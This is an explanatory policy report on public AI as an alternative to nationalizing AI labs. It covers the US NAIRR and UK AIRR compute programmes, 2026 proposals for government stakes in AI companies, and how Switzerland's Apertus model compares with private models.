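# Public AI and National Compute Resources as an Alternative to Nationalizing AI Labs

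## What is public AI, and how does it differ from nationalizing an AI lab?

Public AI is artificial intelligence that public bodies fund, provide and govern, and that the public can use. The term covers both models, such as a state-run chatbot, and the infrastructure they run on, mainly data centres of specialised chips. Nationalization means the state takes ownership or control of an existing company. A government that pursues public AI instead builds or buys its own capacity and leaves companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with their current owners.

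Public AI and nationalization both respond to the complaint that a handful of private firms build and run nearly all the AI systems people use, mostly on private machines. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) started from that complaint and proposed that governments build AI themselves. By 2026 the American debate had moved on to whether the state should own part or all of the leading companies.

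### From research grants to takeover

A government can get involved in AI in at least six ways. The table lists them roughly in order of how much control each gives the government over private labs.

| Form | Who owns the assets | Who decides what to train | What happens to existing companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | The universities or firms that receive the grants | The researchers, within the terms of the grant | Nothing |
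| Public compute | The state, a host university, or companies that lend capacity | Researchers who win time on the machines; a public body picks the projects | They carry on, and some become suppliers |
| Publicly built models | A public body, perhaps with partners | The public body | They carry on, with a public competitor |
| Regulation | The companies | The companies, within legal limits | They stay private and take on duties |
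| Minority shareholding | The companies, with the state holding some of their stock | Company management; the state votes its shares, if they carry votes | They stay private, with the state as one investor |
| Takeover | The state | The state, or managers it appoints | They lose their independence; their owners may or may not receive payment |

Grants, public compute and public models give a government no direct control over a private lab. Any influence they have comes through competition, or through officials who understand the technology better because they have worked on it.

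It is debatable whether regulation or shareholding gives a government more control over an AI lab. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model and on Fable, its publicly available version, without owning a share of the company, as Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*. A passive 2% holding would have given it far less power. Owning shares can even make a government a weaker regulator. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model, as Axios pointed out in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

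### What a government can supply

An AI "stack" is the set of layers that a finished AI product depends on. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper by Sitaraman and Pascal, divides the stack into four. The bottom layer is hardware, meaning the chips and the lithography machines that print them. The second is cloud infrastructure, the data centres that run those chips at scale. The third is data and models, and the top layer is applications, the part a user sees.

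A state can enter at any layer, but some are harder to enter than others. Sitaraman and Pascal describe chips and lithography equipment as monopolies or close to it, and their list of what government should build starts one layer up, with more public data centres, AI training and hosting on a publicly owned cloud, and public data in a form that developers can use. A public data centre under this plan would still buy its chips from the same few suppliers as everyone else. They also want government to hire many more technical staff, arguing that a state without its own expertise ends up depending on expensive consultants. They cite the failed launch of the Affordable Care Act website as a warning.

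Most existing programmes work at the infrastructure layer, and what they provide is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. The main national examples are the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot under the National Science Foundation, and the UK AI Research Resource (AIRR), a set of publicly funded supercomputers. A few units recur in any discussion of them:

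- A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a single multiplication. Developers use it to count the total work in a training run.
- FLOPS means operations per second, and so measures a machine's speed.
- A GPU hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Public programmes usually allocate compute in this unit.
- An H100 equivalent puts a mixed collection of chips on one scale: it is the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing speed.

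GPU hours can be converted into FLOP. A thousand H100s running for thirty days supply 720,000 GPU hours. Each H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOPS in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so together they supply at most about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Real training runs reach well under the peak. At 40%, a reasonable working assumption, the total is about 10^24 FLOP.

At the upper layers, the usual proposal is a public option: a service that government provides alongside private ones, which stay in business. In the United States, for example, people can send parcels through the Postal Service, UPS or FedEx. A public option for AI might be a government chatbot or model-access service. Vincent and colleagues see such a service as a basic level of provision that people could fall back on if a private company changed its terms or neglected their country. They say the main risk is that hardly anyone will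 use a public service unless it is at least competitive with the private ones.

### Two definitions, and two near neighbours

Vincent and colleagues define public AI as "publicly accessible AI models funded, provisioned, and governed by governments or other public bodies". Their examples include a public option for language models, a national AI agency comparable to a national health service, and library-like organisations where people can choose from a variety of models and get help using them. A public body could qualify without having trained the model itself, for example if a ministry ran a privately developed or open-source model as a public service.

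This definition excludes regulation. The paper treats regulation as a separate tool that public AI complements, since officials who have built a system will know more about how to regulate one. The definition would also exclude a model that a government trained for its own intelligence analysts, because the public could not use it.

Sitaraman and Pascal define public AI differently, as publicly provided, owned and operated layers of the AI stack, plus public-utility-style regulation of the private AI industry to protect competition and restrain abuses of market power. Under this definition, a law regulating private cloud companies could count as public AI even if the state built nothing. The definition does not require public access, and it explicitly includes bespoke applications for national security, their paper's main concern. In *Policy 101*, a Harvard primer, Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir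 adopt the Vanderbilt wording but would let non-profit organisations as well as government build the systems.

Whether a programme counts as public AI depends on the definition. Vincent and colleagues list NAIRR among the early steps towards public AI, while Sitaraman and Pascal say that neither the pilot nor the larger concept is truly public. The two groups disagree about the role of contractors. In their 2023 paper, Vincent and colleagues count choosing vendors among government's particular skills, and cite the COVID-19 vaccines and the Human Genome Project as shared enterprises that governments assembled from many organisations. Sitaraman and Pascal see contracting out as a large part of how the state lost its technical capacity.

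In an essay for Aspen Digital, Diego Burga quotes a looser definition from Joshua Tan, who co-wrote the 2023 paper. Tan describes public AI systems as publicly accessible, publicly funded, publicly provisioned *or* governed by a public body. Read literally, the "or" would include a private model that had received a single government grant. The stricter wording, with "and", is more useful for comparing public AI with nationalization because it requires considering who pays for a system, who runs it and who may use it.

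Sovereign AI and open-weight models often come up in the same discussions. "Sovereign AI" usually means AI that a country can build or run under its own jurisdiction, without depending on foreign suppliers. A domestic company with a domestic data centre can meet that definition while serving only its paying customers. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. That hardware is expensive, and the developer still decided what to train and may keep the next version closed. Burga objects that neither sovereignty nor open weights guarantee that a system will serve public goals.

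The categories can overlap. Vincent and colleagues observe that the same model with the same weights could be public, private or open-source, depending on who operates it and on what terms. Burga's examples of public AI are varied. Empire AI, a partnership between New York State and universities there, supplies computing power to researchers and small businesses. SEA-LION, a Singaporean project with government and private backers, builds language models for Southeast Asian languages that commercial developers serve poorly.

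### The 2026 argument over ownership

None of this changes who owns the labs, which became a matter of debate in Washington in the summer of 2026. On 18 June Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, introduced S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would levy a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. Mollenkamp, in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, gives the threshold as $200 million in annual sales. Newsday reports that companies reaching the threshold later would also owe the tax.

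The stock would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund like those of Norway and Alaska. Seven commissioners would run it, nominated by the president from a list supplied by Congress and confirmed by the Senate. They would vote the fund's shares, and their mandate would include worker welfare, public safety and fair competition, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. Companies with both AI and non-AI businesses would have to split them. With half the votes, the commission could block a shareholder resolution, and with one allied investor it could pass one. That puts the bill on the border between a shareholding and a takeover, although shareholders elect boards and do not normally vote on training runs.

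In its release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders put the fund's value at $7 trillion, enough for a 5% annual dividend of more than $1,000 per person. That matches the arithmetic, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, shared among about 340 million people. But Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told Mueller not to expect normal dividends from AI companies for a very long time, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay its own. Sanders's office also promises that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any fall in value. That is true only in the sense that the Treasury would have paid nothing for the stock, because a fund that owned half the shares would take half the loss.

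By mid-August, BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, had recorded one sponsor for the bill and no action since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day it was introduced. Mollenkamp judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027.

President Trump is interested in smaller, voluntary stakes. His administration already had a model in the chipmaker Intel, where it turned a Biden-era grant into a stake of about 10%. By July 2026, that stake was worth five times its cost, according to *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* counts thirty announced ownership deals since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion. Fortune (2026) found that nine of these, all in quantum computing, were closer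 to term sheets than to signed agreements.

The government stakes in AI companies under discussion in June ranged from 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) put the value of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion and noted that such a holding would also give the government a reason to help the companies grow. Mueller reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put any shares into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Mueller found no decision as of 17 June and little interest in the industry outside OpenAI, which had first pitched the idea. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, opposed government stakes and warned against nationalization, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar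 calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later offered the government a 5% stake in the company, under a plan in which other labs would give up similar stakes. The plan was still only a proposal in early July, when Axios described the talks as very preliminary and Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining.

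Some on the left thought the half that Sanders proposed was too little, and Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argued for going further. Jacobin also published *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), which argues that AI is a tool for cheapening labour and concentrating power, and that changing its owner would not alter that.

The most sweeping demand came from the national-security journalist Spencer Ackerman, whose 30 October column, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Many readers took the column for a bailout plan, partly because France had paid shareholders heavily in its nationalizations of the 1980s. Ackerman replied on 2 November with *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), which argued that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use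 the Defense Production Act to seize the companies.

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the president put government orders first and steer the supply of critical goods, but these powers fall well short of ownership of a company. The Fifth Amendment also requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Compensating the owners of OpenAI or Anthropic would be enormously expensive, since each company is heading for a valuation of around $1 trillion, according to Mueller. Asked about nationalization, Altman said it did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism.

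The price would be lower if the companies failed. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the state should take over at that point. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, co-wrote the Harvard primer and has long advocated a public option for AI. His co-author is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.

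## What do the US and UK national AI resources provide, and who controls them?

The American NAIRR and the British AIRR both provide computing time for research. NAIRR combines machines at federally funded supercomputing centres with credits and software that companies donate. AIRR uses supercomputers that the British government paid for and universities run. The US government has less control over what NAIRR offers than the British government has over AIRR, because companies can stop donating.

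### How NAIRR shrank between plan and pilot

NAIRR began with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF) to set up a task force on whether the country should have a shared AI research resource and how to build one. The task force had twelve experts, drawn equally from government, universities and private organisations. *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (NAIRR Task Force, 2023) proposed building the resource and spending $2.6 billion on it over six years.

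Most of the money, $2.25 billion, was for resources such as computers, data and software. Agencies would invest $750 million every two years and replace each purchase after six years to keep the equipment up to date. An independent operating body would run the service day to day on $55–65 million a year, and another $5 million a year would fund outside evaluation.

The Task Force wanted a federated system, in which many organisations would each run a part. The operating body would manage a single portal, while other organisations would compete for federal money to run the computers behind it. A steering committee of senior officials from several agencies would set the overall direction.

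Congress never provided the $2.6 billion. President Biden ordered a pilot in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and NSF launched it in January 2024. The pilot kept the federated design but had far less than the planned purchasing budget, so it relied on in-kind contributions, meaning chips, cloud credits or model access that companies and agencies gave instead of money. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept the pilot, and his AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported it. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, but NSF is now making it permanent.

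By March 2026 the programme had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. By September NSF counted over 800 research projects and more than 25 private-sector partners. These totals are hard to interpret because a "project" could have received a large block of GPU time or a small batch of credits.

On 1 September 2026 NSF announced the NAIRR Operations Center, which will turn the pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, on an award of $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The Operations Center will build a national portal, coordinate the organisations that provide resources, and train and support users.

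The award works out at $7 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the Task Force thought an operating body would need. Some of the gap is because the Task Force's operating body would have had far more equipment to coordinate. But the main duties are much the same, and the award comes with nothing close to the $2.25 billion for computers and data.

NSF also has a $100 million programme, the NSF State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which will expand access to computing through local partnerships. The Operations Center will coordinate with it. A separate $400 million NSF investment is for a national network of automated laboratories, not for NAIRR. NSF describes that network as a core part of its contribution to the Genesis Mission, the White House's initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Ashley Atkins, the Operations Center's deputy director, told Bruch that the Center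 is also aligned with the Genesis Mission because it gives the wider research community access to computing and data.

### Who supplies NAIRR, and who gets to use it

In September 2025, the newest Nvidia chips on NAIRR's federally supported machines were H100s and the closely related Grace Hopper chips. The figures for five university-run machines in the slides *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) add up to 1,360 of these chips. Vista, in Texas, had the most, with 608. Researchers could also apply to use older Nvidia chips and less conventional hardware from companies such as Cerebras. NAIRR users share some of the machines with other researchers, because NSF also gives out time on them through another programme, ACCESS.

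Companies provide the rest. NSF's list of contributions includes $30 million in support from Nvidia, $24 million of which is computing on its DGX Cloud, and $20 million in Microsoft Azure credits. NSF also announced that Voltage Park, a cloud company, would donate one million H100 GPU hours, equivalent to running only about 114 chips for a year.

The AI labs gave much less. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts, plus up to $250,000 in model access for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic offered ten climate researchers access to its Claude model.

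By September 2025 three of the biggest contributors, Nvidia DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud Platform, were "On Pause", according to Michael and Middelkoop, who gave no reason. Nvidia's cloud computing had been the largest contribution with a published dollar value. NSF's list of 28 nongovernmental partners records what they committed during the pilot, so it is a poor guide to what a researcher can get in a given month.

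To get a full allocation, a researcher writes a proposal of up to three pages explaining the project and how much computing it needs. At least two reviewers assess it in a round held about once a month. A committee then matches successful projects with resources, and may cut the amount or switch the applicant to a different machine. Applicants hear back within three months. Those who succeed have a year to use their allocation and must share their results openly. A quicker route offers small allocations for testing, with a decision in two weeks.

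NSF manages the programme, but the companies help decide which projects use their products, because every organisation that provides resources has a representative on the matching committee. Michael and Middelkoop note that applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask for their proposals to be hidden from the non-government partners. A researcher studying the flaws of a company's model might have good reason to ask for this.

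The government of the day also influences NAIRR's priorities. The Task Force proposed an ethics advisory board and made increasing the diversity of talent in AI one of its four goals. Diversity is no longer among NSF's goals, which are now to accelerate discovery, expand the workforce, increase the use of public and private resources, and advance interpretability, security and trust. Government Executive reported that NSF began cancelling large numbers of grants in April 2025, after the Department of Government Efficiency judged them too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Some of the cancelled grants were for research on deepfake detection. An NSF-run resource is exposed to the same kind of pressure, even if its users never deal with a politician.

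### What the CREATE AI Act would change

The 2020 Act created the Task Force but not NAIRR itself. The CREATE AI Act, introduced as S. 4441 in the Senate and H.R. 2385 in the House, would put NAIRR into law.

The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would have NAIRR "connect United States researchers and educators to computational, data, software, and educational resources" provided by federal agencies, state governments and nongovernmental organisations. This is essentially the pilot's model, in which NAIRR arranges access to machines that others own. The bill would let NSF acquire new resources, but it specifies no amount of funding for them. It also gives NSF no power over private labs, which could decide how much, if anything, to contribute.

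Eligible users would be researchers, teachers and students at American universities, non-profits, government bodies, federally funded research centres, and small businesses that had already received federal funding. NSF and the White House science office could jointly admit other kinds of organisation. The bill would bar anyone working for certain foreign governments. NSF could charge for access but would have to keep a free tier, whose size would depend on the money available.

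The Senate bill would require NSF to establish NAIRR within a year, but the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) would have NSF do so only if its director found that the pilot had been successful. The House text sets no budget either.

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved H.R. 2385 by 29 to 0. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, warning that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. The vote suggests that almost nobody objects to the idea, but it committed no money. In early September LegiScan's *US HB2385* still showed no vote by the full House. In June BillTrack50 showed no progress on the Senate bill since its referral to the Commerce Committee on 29 April.

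An earlier Senate version also moved slowly. According to FastDemocracy's *CREATE AI Act of 2024*, senators introduced it in July 2023, and it reached the Senate calendar only on 17 December 2024, a few weeks before that Congress ended. The current bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also drafted a wider AI framework that would include NAIRR alongside safety rules for frontier models, the most capable ones. But the draft would override many state AI laws, which is far more controversial than giving researchers computing time. NAIRR could therefore pass as part of a larger bargain or fail because of an unrelated dispute.

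### The British machines

The UK launched AIRR in July 2025 with two supercomputers. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines an H100-class GPU with a conventional processor. NAIRR's federally supported machines had about a quarter as many comparable chips in September 2025. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, had 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to the government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

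Zenith, a Cambridge machine with AMD chips, has since replaced Dawn. It came out of a £36 million upgrade that the government announced in early 2026 (insideHPC, *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge*, 2026) and has about six times Dawn's computing power. Official documents are inconsistent about the change. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry in charge of AIRR, still listed Dawn as a current machine in late July, but the government's summary, *AI Research Resource*, names only Isambard-AI and Zenith. HTN, a health technology news site, also reported that Zenith had replaced Dawn.

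In January 2025 the government promised to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, and it has committed an extra £1 billion to the expansion. The largest project so far is a £750 million supercomputer that the prime minister announced in June 2026. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), which invited organisations to offer a site, gives a breakdown of the budget:

- £150 million will buy new kinds of chip for inference, which means running a trained model. DSIT will use an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product before it is widely available.
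- £250 million will buy more specialised hardware for the machine's second phase.
- £350 million will cover hardware from established suppliers, the data centre and related infrastructure.

More than half of the money is therefore for specialised hardware, and DSIT describes this hardware mainly in terms of inference, which suits researchers who want to run large numbers of AI agents. This split leaves less money for general-purpose chips, which are the safer choice for training a large model from scratch. DSIT expects the first phase to open in early 2028, using up to 10 megawatts of power, and the full machine to follow in the 2029–30 financial year, using 20 to 30 megawatts.

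DSIT wants a British organisation with experience of running national computing services to host the machine. The host will run the site and keep it secure, but DSIT will decide who may use the machine and on what terms. Similarly, Bristol and Cambridge operate the existing machines, while UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, publishes the application rules. AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia are official partners in AIRR. The government does not depend on them to donate computing time each year, but it depends on American chip designers for the hardware and will have to return to them or find alternatives whenever it expands AIRR.

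### Who gets time on AIRR

AIRR is free to use, but projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. Applicants choose a route based on the size of their project. The last column of the table shows how many chips running non-stop would use up each allowance.

| Route | Who can apply | Allowance | Equivalent number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, industry and other UK organisations | 10,000 GPU hours over three months | About 5 |
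| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK organisations developing AI products | 20,000 GPU hours over three months | About 9 |
| Innovator | Larger projects; applications closed in January 2026 | 50,000 to 150,000 GPU hours over six months | 11 to 34 |
| Sovereign AI | A small number of startups that the government considers strategically significant | Up to 1 million GPU hours | About 114, if spread over a year |

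The first two routes are for trial work, such as testing code or developing a prototype. Even for Innovator projects, UKRI releases the full award only when a team has shown that its work is feasible and can scale up, for example by using 10,000 GPU hours first.

The Sovereign AI route belongs to a £500 million government fund that invests directly in British AI startups, much as a venture capital firm would. Each company can receive up to one million GPU hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Sovereign AI chooses among applicants based on their relevance to national capability, their growth prospects, the quality and ambition of their technical work, and their need for computing power.

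Of the seven companies in the first group, Callosum received an equity investment and the other six received time on AIRR, according to the startup news site 150sec. Computer Weekly reported that the Fund also agreed a right of first refusal on investment with some of the six, which gives it an early chance to buy shares. So the British government is using public computing power partly to help create private AI companies, and may end up owning small parts of them. NAIRR users must share their results openly, whereas startups use AIRR to build businesses and may only ever offer the models they train to the public as products.

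Demand far exceeds supply. In June 2026, Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported that the Fund had received more than 200 applications in three months, for a total of over 67 million GPU hours. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips would supply about 48 million GPU hours if they ran all year without a break. The startups had asked for about 1.4 times that, and they were competing with university researchers across the country.

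Requests are an imperfect measure of need, since applicants have good reason to ask for a lot of computing time when it is free. Zenith also adds some capacity. But the Fund intends to invest directly in 40 to 50 companies, 150sec reported, and if 48 companies each used the maximum of one million hours in the same year, they would take up all of Isambard-AI. The Fund responded to the applications by doubling the computing time set aside for the startups it supports. Until the new supercomputer opens in 2028, most of any increase will have to come from Zenith, from idle time on Isambard-AI, or from hours that other researchers would have used.

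## Could a government build a competitive AI model of its own?

Switzerland has shown that public institutions can build a working language model. Matching the best private models is much harder. The companies that build them have far more computing power than NAIRR or AIRR, and the Swiss results suggest that limited data and experience also hold public developers back.

### Public and private computing power

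CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the first NAIRR machines had a combined speed of 3.77 × 10^18 FLOPS, equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. Most of that, 87.5%, came from Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that was due to close that October. The other machines together were equivalent to about 600 H100s. Meta planned to buy more than 350,000 H100s by the end of the year.

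Training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At 3.77 × 10^18 FLOP per second, that would take about 64 days if every chip ran at full speed on that one project, but other sciences needed the machines too. The time NAIRR had given to AI projects came to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 15% of the GPT-4 figure, and many projects shared it. The true total was somewhat higher, because CSET left out the 750,000 hours (of 3.3 million) that NAIRR had not yet assigned to a particular machine.

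Since then the public share of the world's AI computing power has kept shrinking. The research group Epoch AI found that the private share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, as private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year and public capacity 1.8-fold. By another Epoch AI estimate, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They rent out a lot of it, so a government could become a customer instead of building its own data centres, but it would then depend on the companies whose dominance public AI is supposed to reduce.

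The spending gap is just as wide. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $770 billion on capital investments in 2026, or about $2.1 billion a day. Britain plans to spend £750 million on a supercomputer, about as much as these companies would spend in half a day.

That supercomputer will use 20 to 30 megawatts when it is complete in 2029–30. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, already had an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is 32 to 47 times as much. Chips will do more work per watt by 2030, but private companies will be buying those chips too.

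Some governments are working on projects as large as private ones, but in partnership with companies. Epoch AI's data include a planned 500-megawatt Saudi project and a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and classify both as joint public-private ventures. OpenAI is listed as a user of part of the Abu Dhabi campus. The host countries could gain a lot of computing power from these projects and still not have a model of their own.

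### What Switzerland built

Apertus is the best-documented model from a public developer. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. It has two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). Both trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, from 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text was not in English.

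Training the larger version used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips in Alps, a CSCS supercomputer. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put its training compute at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the GPT-4 estimate. A common rule of thumb, six times parameters times tokens, gives a slightly lower 6.3 × 10^24 because it ignores some operations that they included.

The run took about 6 million GPU hours, excluding failures and downtime. The team ran into many problems, including a faulty chip driver, a bug in the Linux operating system and storage that was too slow. After fixing them, it estimated that it could repeat the run in about 90 days.

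Apertus is far more open than most open-weight models because its developers published the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the model as well as the weights. When preparing the training data, they left out text from websites that block AI crawlers, even if a crawler had collected it before the block existed.

### What AIRR could train

Apertus's training figures can also be used to estimate what Britain could train, because Isambard-AI uses the same type of chip as Alps. Training Apertus used 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP over 6 million GPU hours, or about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU hour, which is about 31% of the chip's peak speed.

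Researchers can apply for up to 1.4 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI through the open-access route in UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*. The maximum award would provide about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the Apertus rate, or 2 × 10^24 at 40% of peak. By the rule of thumb, the lower figure is enough to train a model the size of the smaller Apertus about twice, but it is less than a tenth of what GPT-4 needed.

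Running all 5,448 of the machine's chips for a year at the Apertus rate would supply about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the full machine could match GPT-4's training compute in roughly five months. To do this, the government would have to shut out nearly all other users. UKRI and DSIT have kept that option open by reserving the right to pause projects for "urgent national requirements". But AIRR's normal process is poorly suited to a single national model, because open-access applicants review one another's proposals and a partial lottery decides between some of the good ones.

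The planned British supercomputer would make a project like Apertus much easier. The 4,096 chips that trained Apertus in Switzerland drew about 2.3 megawatts, roughly a tenth of what the new machine will use. Although the British machine will be far smaller than Colossus 2, it could therefore train several models on the scale of Apertus each year if enough of its hardware suits training.

### How good is Apertus?

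The Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus, calls the model competitive with top open models of the same size, but its own test results only partly support this. The table compares the developers' chat-tuned version of Apertus with three open-weight models from private companies. All scores are percentages from Hernández-Cano and colleagues.

| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) |
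|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 | 79.1 |
| Coding and mathematics, average of six tests | 54.4 | 74.3 | 74.6 | 68.8 |
| Reasoning and following instructions, average of six tests | 61.8 | 83.8 | 79.4 | 73.3 |
| Common sense in several languages (multilingual HellaSwag) | 55.3 | 53.8 | 51.5 | 40.4 |

Apertus scored highest on the multilingual test, which reflects its developers' goals. On the other three tests in the table, it scored lower than even Qwen3 8B, which has about a ninth as many parameters.

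Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama models on a similar number of tokens to Apertus, so the training runs used roughly the same amount of computing. A shortage of chips therefore does not explain the gap with Llama. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that most of the other models had gone through an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which improves mathematics and coding. That can explain only part of the gap, because Apertus was already behind before any such tuning. The untuned version scored 65.2% on general knowledge, against 75.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and 83.3% for Qwen2.5 72B.

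Openness may have lowered Apertus's performance. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which built a version of its SEA-LION model on Apertus, told the Swiss news site Swissinfo that fully open models perform worse because their developers cannot use some data. But excluding data from websites that opted out removed only about 8% of the tokens in the main English dataset and 4% in the multilingual one. The also fully open OLMo 2, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, beat Apertus on the first three rows of the table with less than half as many parameters. OLMo 2 concentrates on English, so the Swiss decision to cover so many languages may have lowered Apertus's performance on those rows.

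Other public projects have had mixed results. A preview version of the EU-funded model EuroLLM, with only 22 billion parameters, averaged 53.0% on the coding and mathematics tests, almost the same as Apertus. Salamandra, a 7-billion-parameter model from the public supercomputing centre in Barcelona, averaged 19.4%.

By the time Apertus came out, the best private models were well ahead of all of these. Federico Magnolfi of the Swiss company Artificialy estimated that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at launch (quoted in Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Swissinfo). Artificialy uses Apertus extensively and has no obvious reason to understate its performance.

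The best open-weight models are much closer to the frontier. They have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers cannot train on the questions. Even so, a government that only wants a capable model would do better to download one from a private company and run it on public machines than to train its own from scratch.

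The Swiss team is still trying to catch up. For Apertus 1.5, from July 2026, it trained the larger version of the original model on 2 trillion more tokens and the smaller version on 4 trillion more. The new model accepts images and audio and has an optional "thinking" mode for harder problems. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the model cannot use software tools in that mode. This is a serious limit because leading models now work as agents, planning a task and using tools to carry it out.

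Apertus 2.0 is due in 2027 and could be up to ten times larger. Schlag (2026), one of the project's leaders, said the goal is to narrow the gap with leading open-weight models, not with the frontier. If the model used every parameter for every token, training a version ten times the size on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or seven months on every chip in Alps. Schlag expects it to cost no more to run than the current model, which suggests a design that uses only a fraction of the parameters for each token. That would also greatly reduce the compute needed for training.

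### The case against trying

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, thinks it makes no sense for a government to compete with the leading AI companies. His *A critique of the call for public AI* responds almost line by line to Sitaraman and Pascal's proposal for the United States. Lockwood worked at NERSC, a Department of Energy supercomputing centre, before he joined Microsoft, where he was an AI infrastructure engineer when he wrote the critique. By January 2026 he had moved to VAST Data, which sells data systems for AI. Microsoft and VAST Data both benefit when private companies build the data centres, though he wrote that his views were his own.

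Lockwood's main objection is about staff. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for affordable employees who care about the public mission, but Lockwood says such people do not exist in AI. "You can't go down to the local Walmart and just buy AI expertise," he writes. He argues that a government would have to pay its best engineers more than the president earns, and that many would still dislike the slow pace and bureaucracy. If it trained its own experts, he says, companies would hire them away.

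A government that wanted its own frontier model would also have to pay again for data centres, their operation and the development of models. Lockwood points out that most of the money goes into these, rather than into the applications for health or poverty that public AI's supporters like to talk about.

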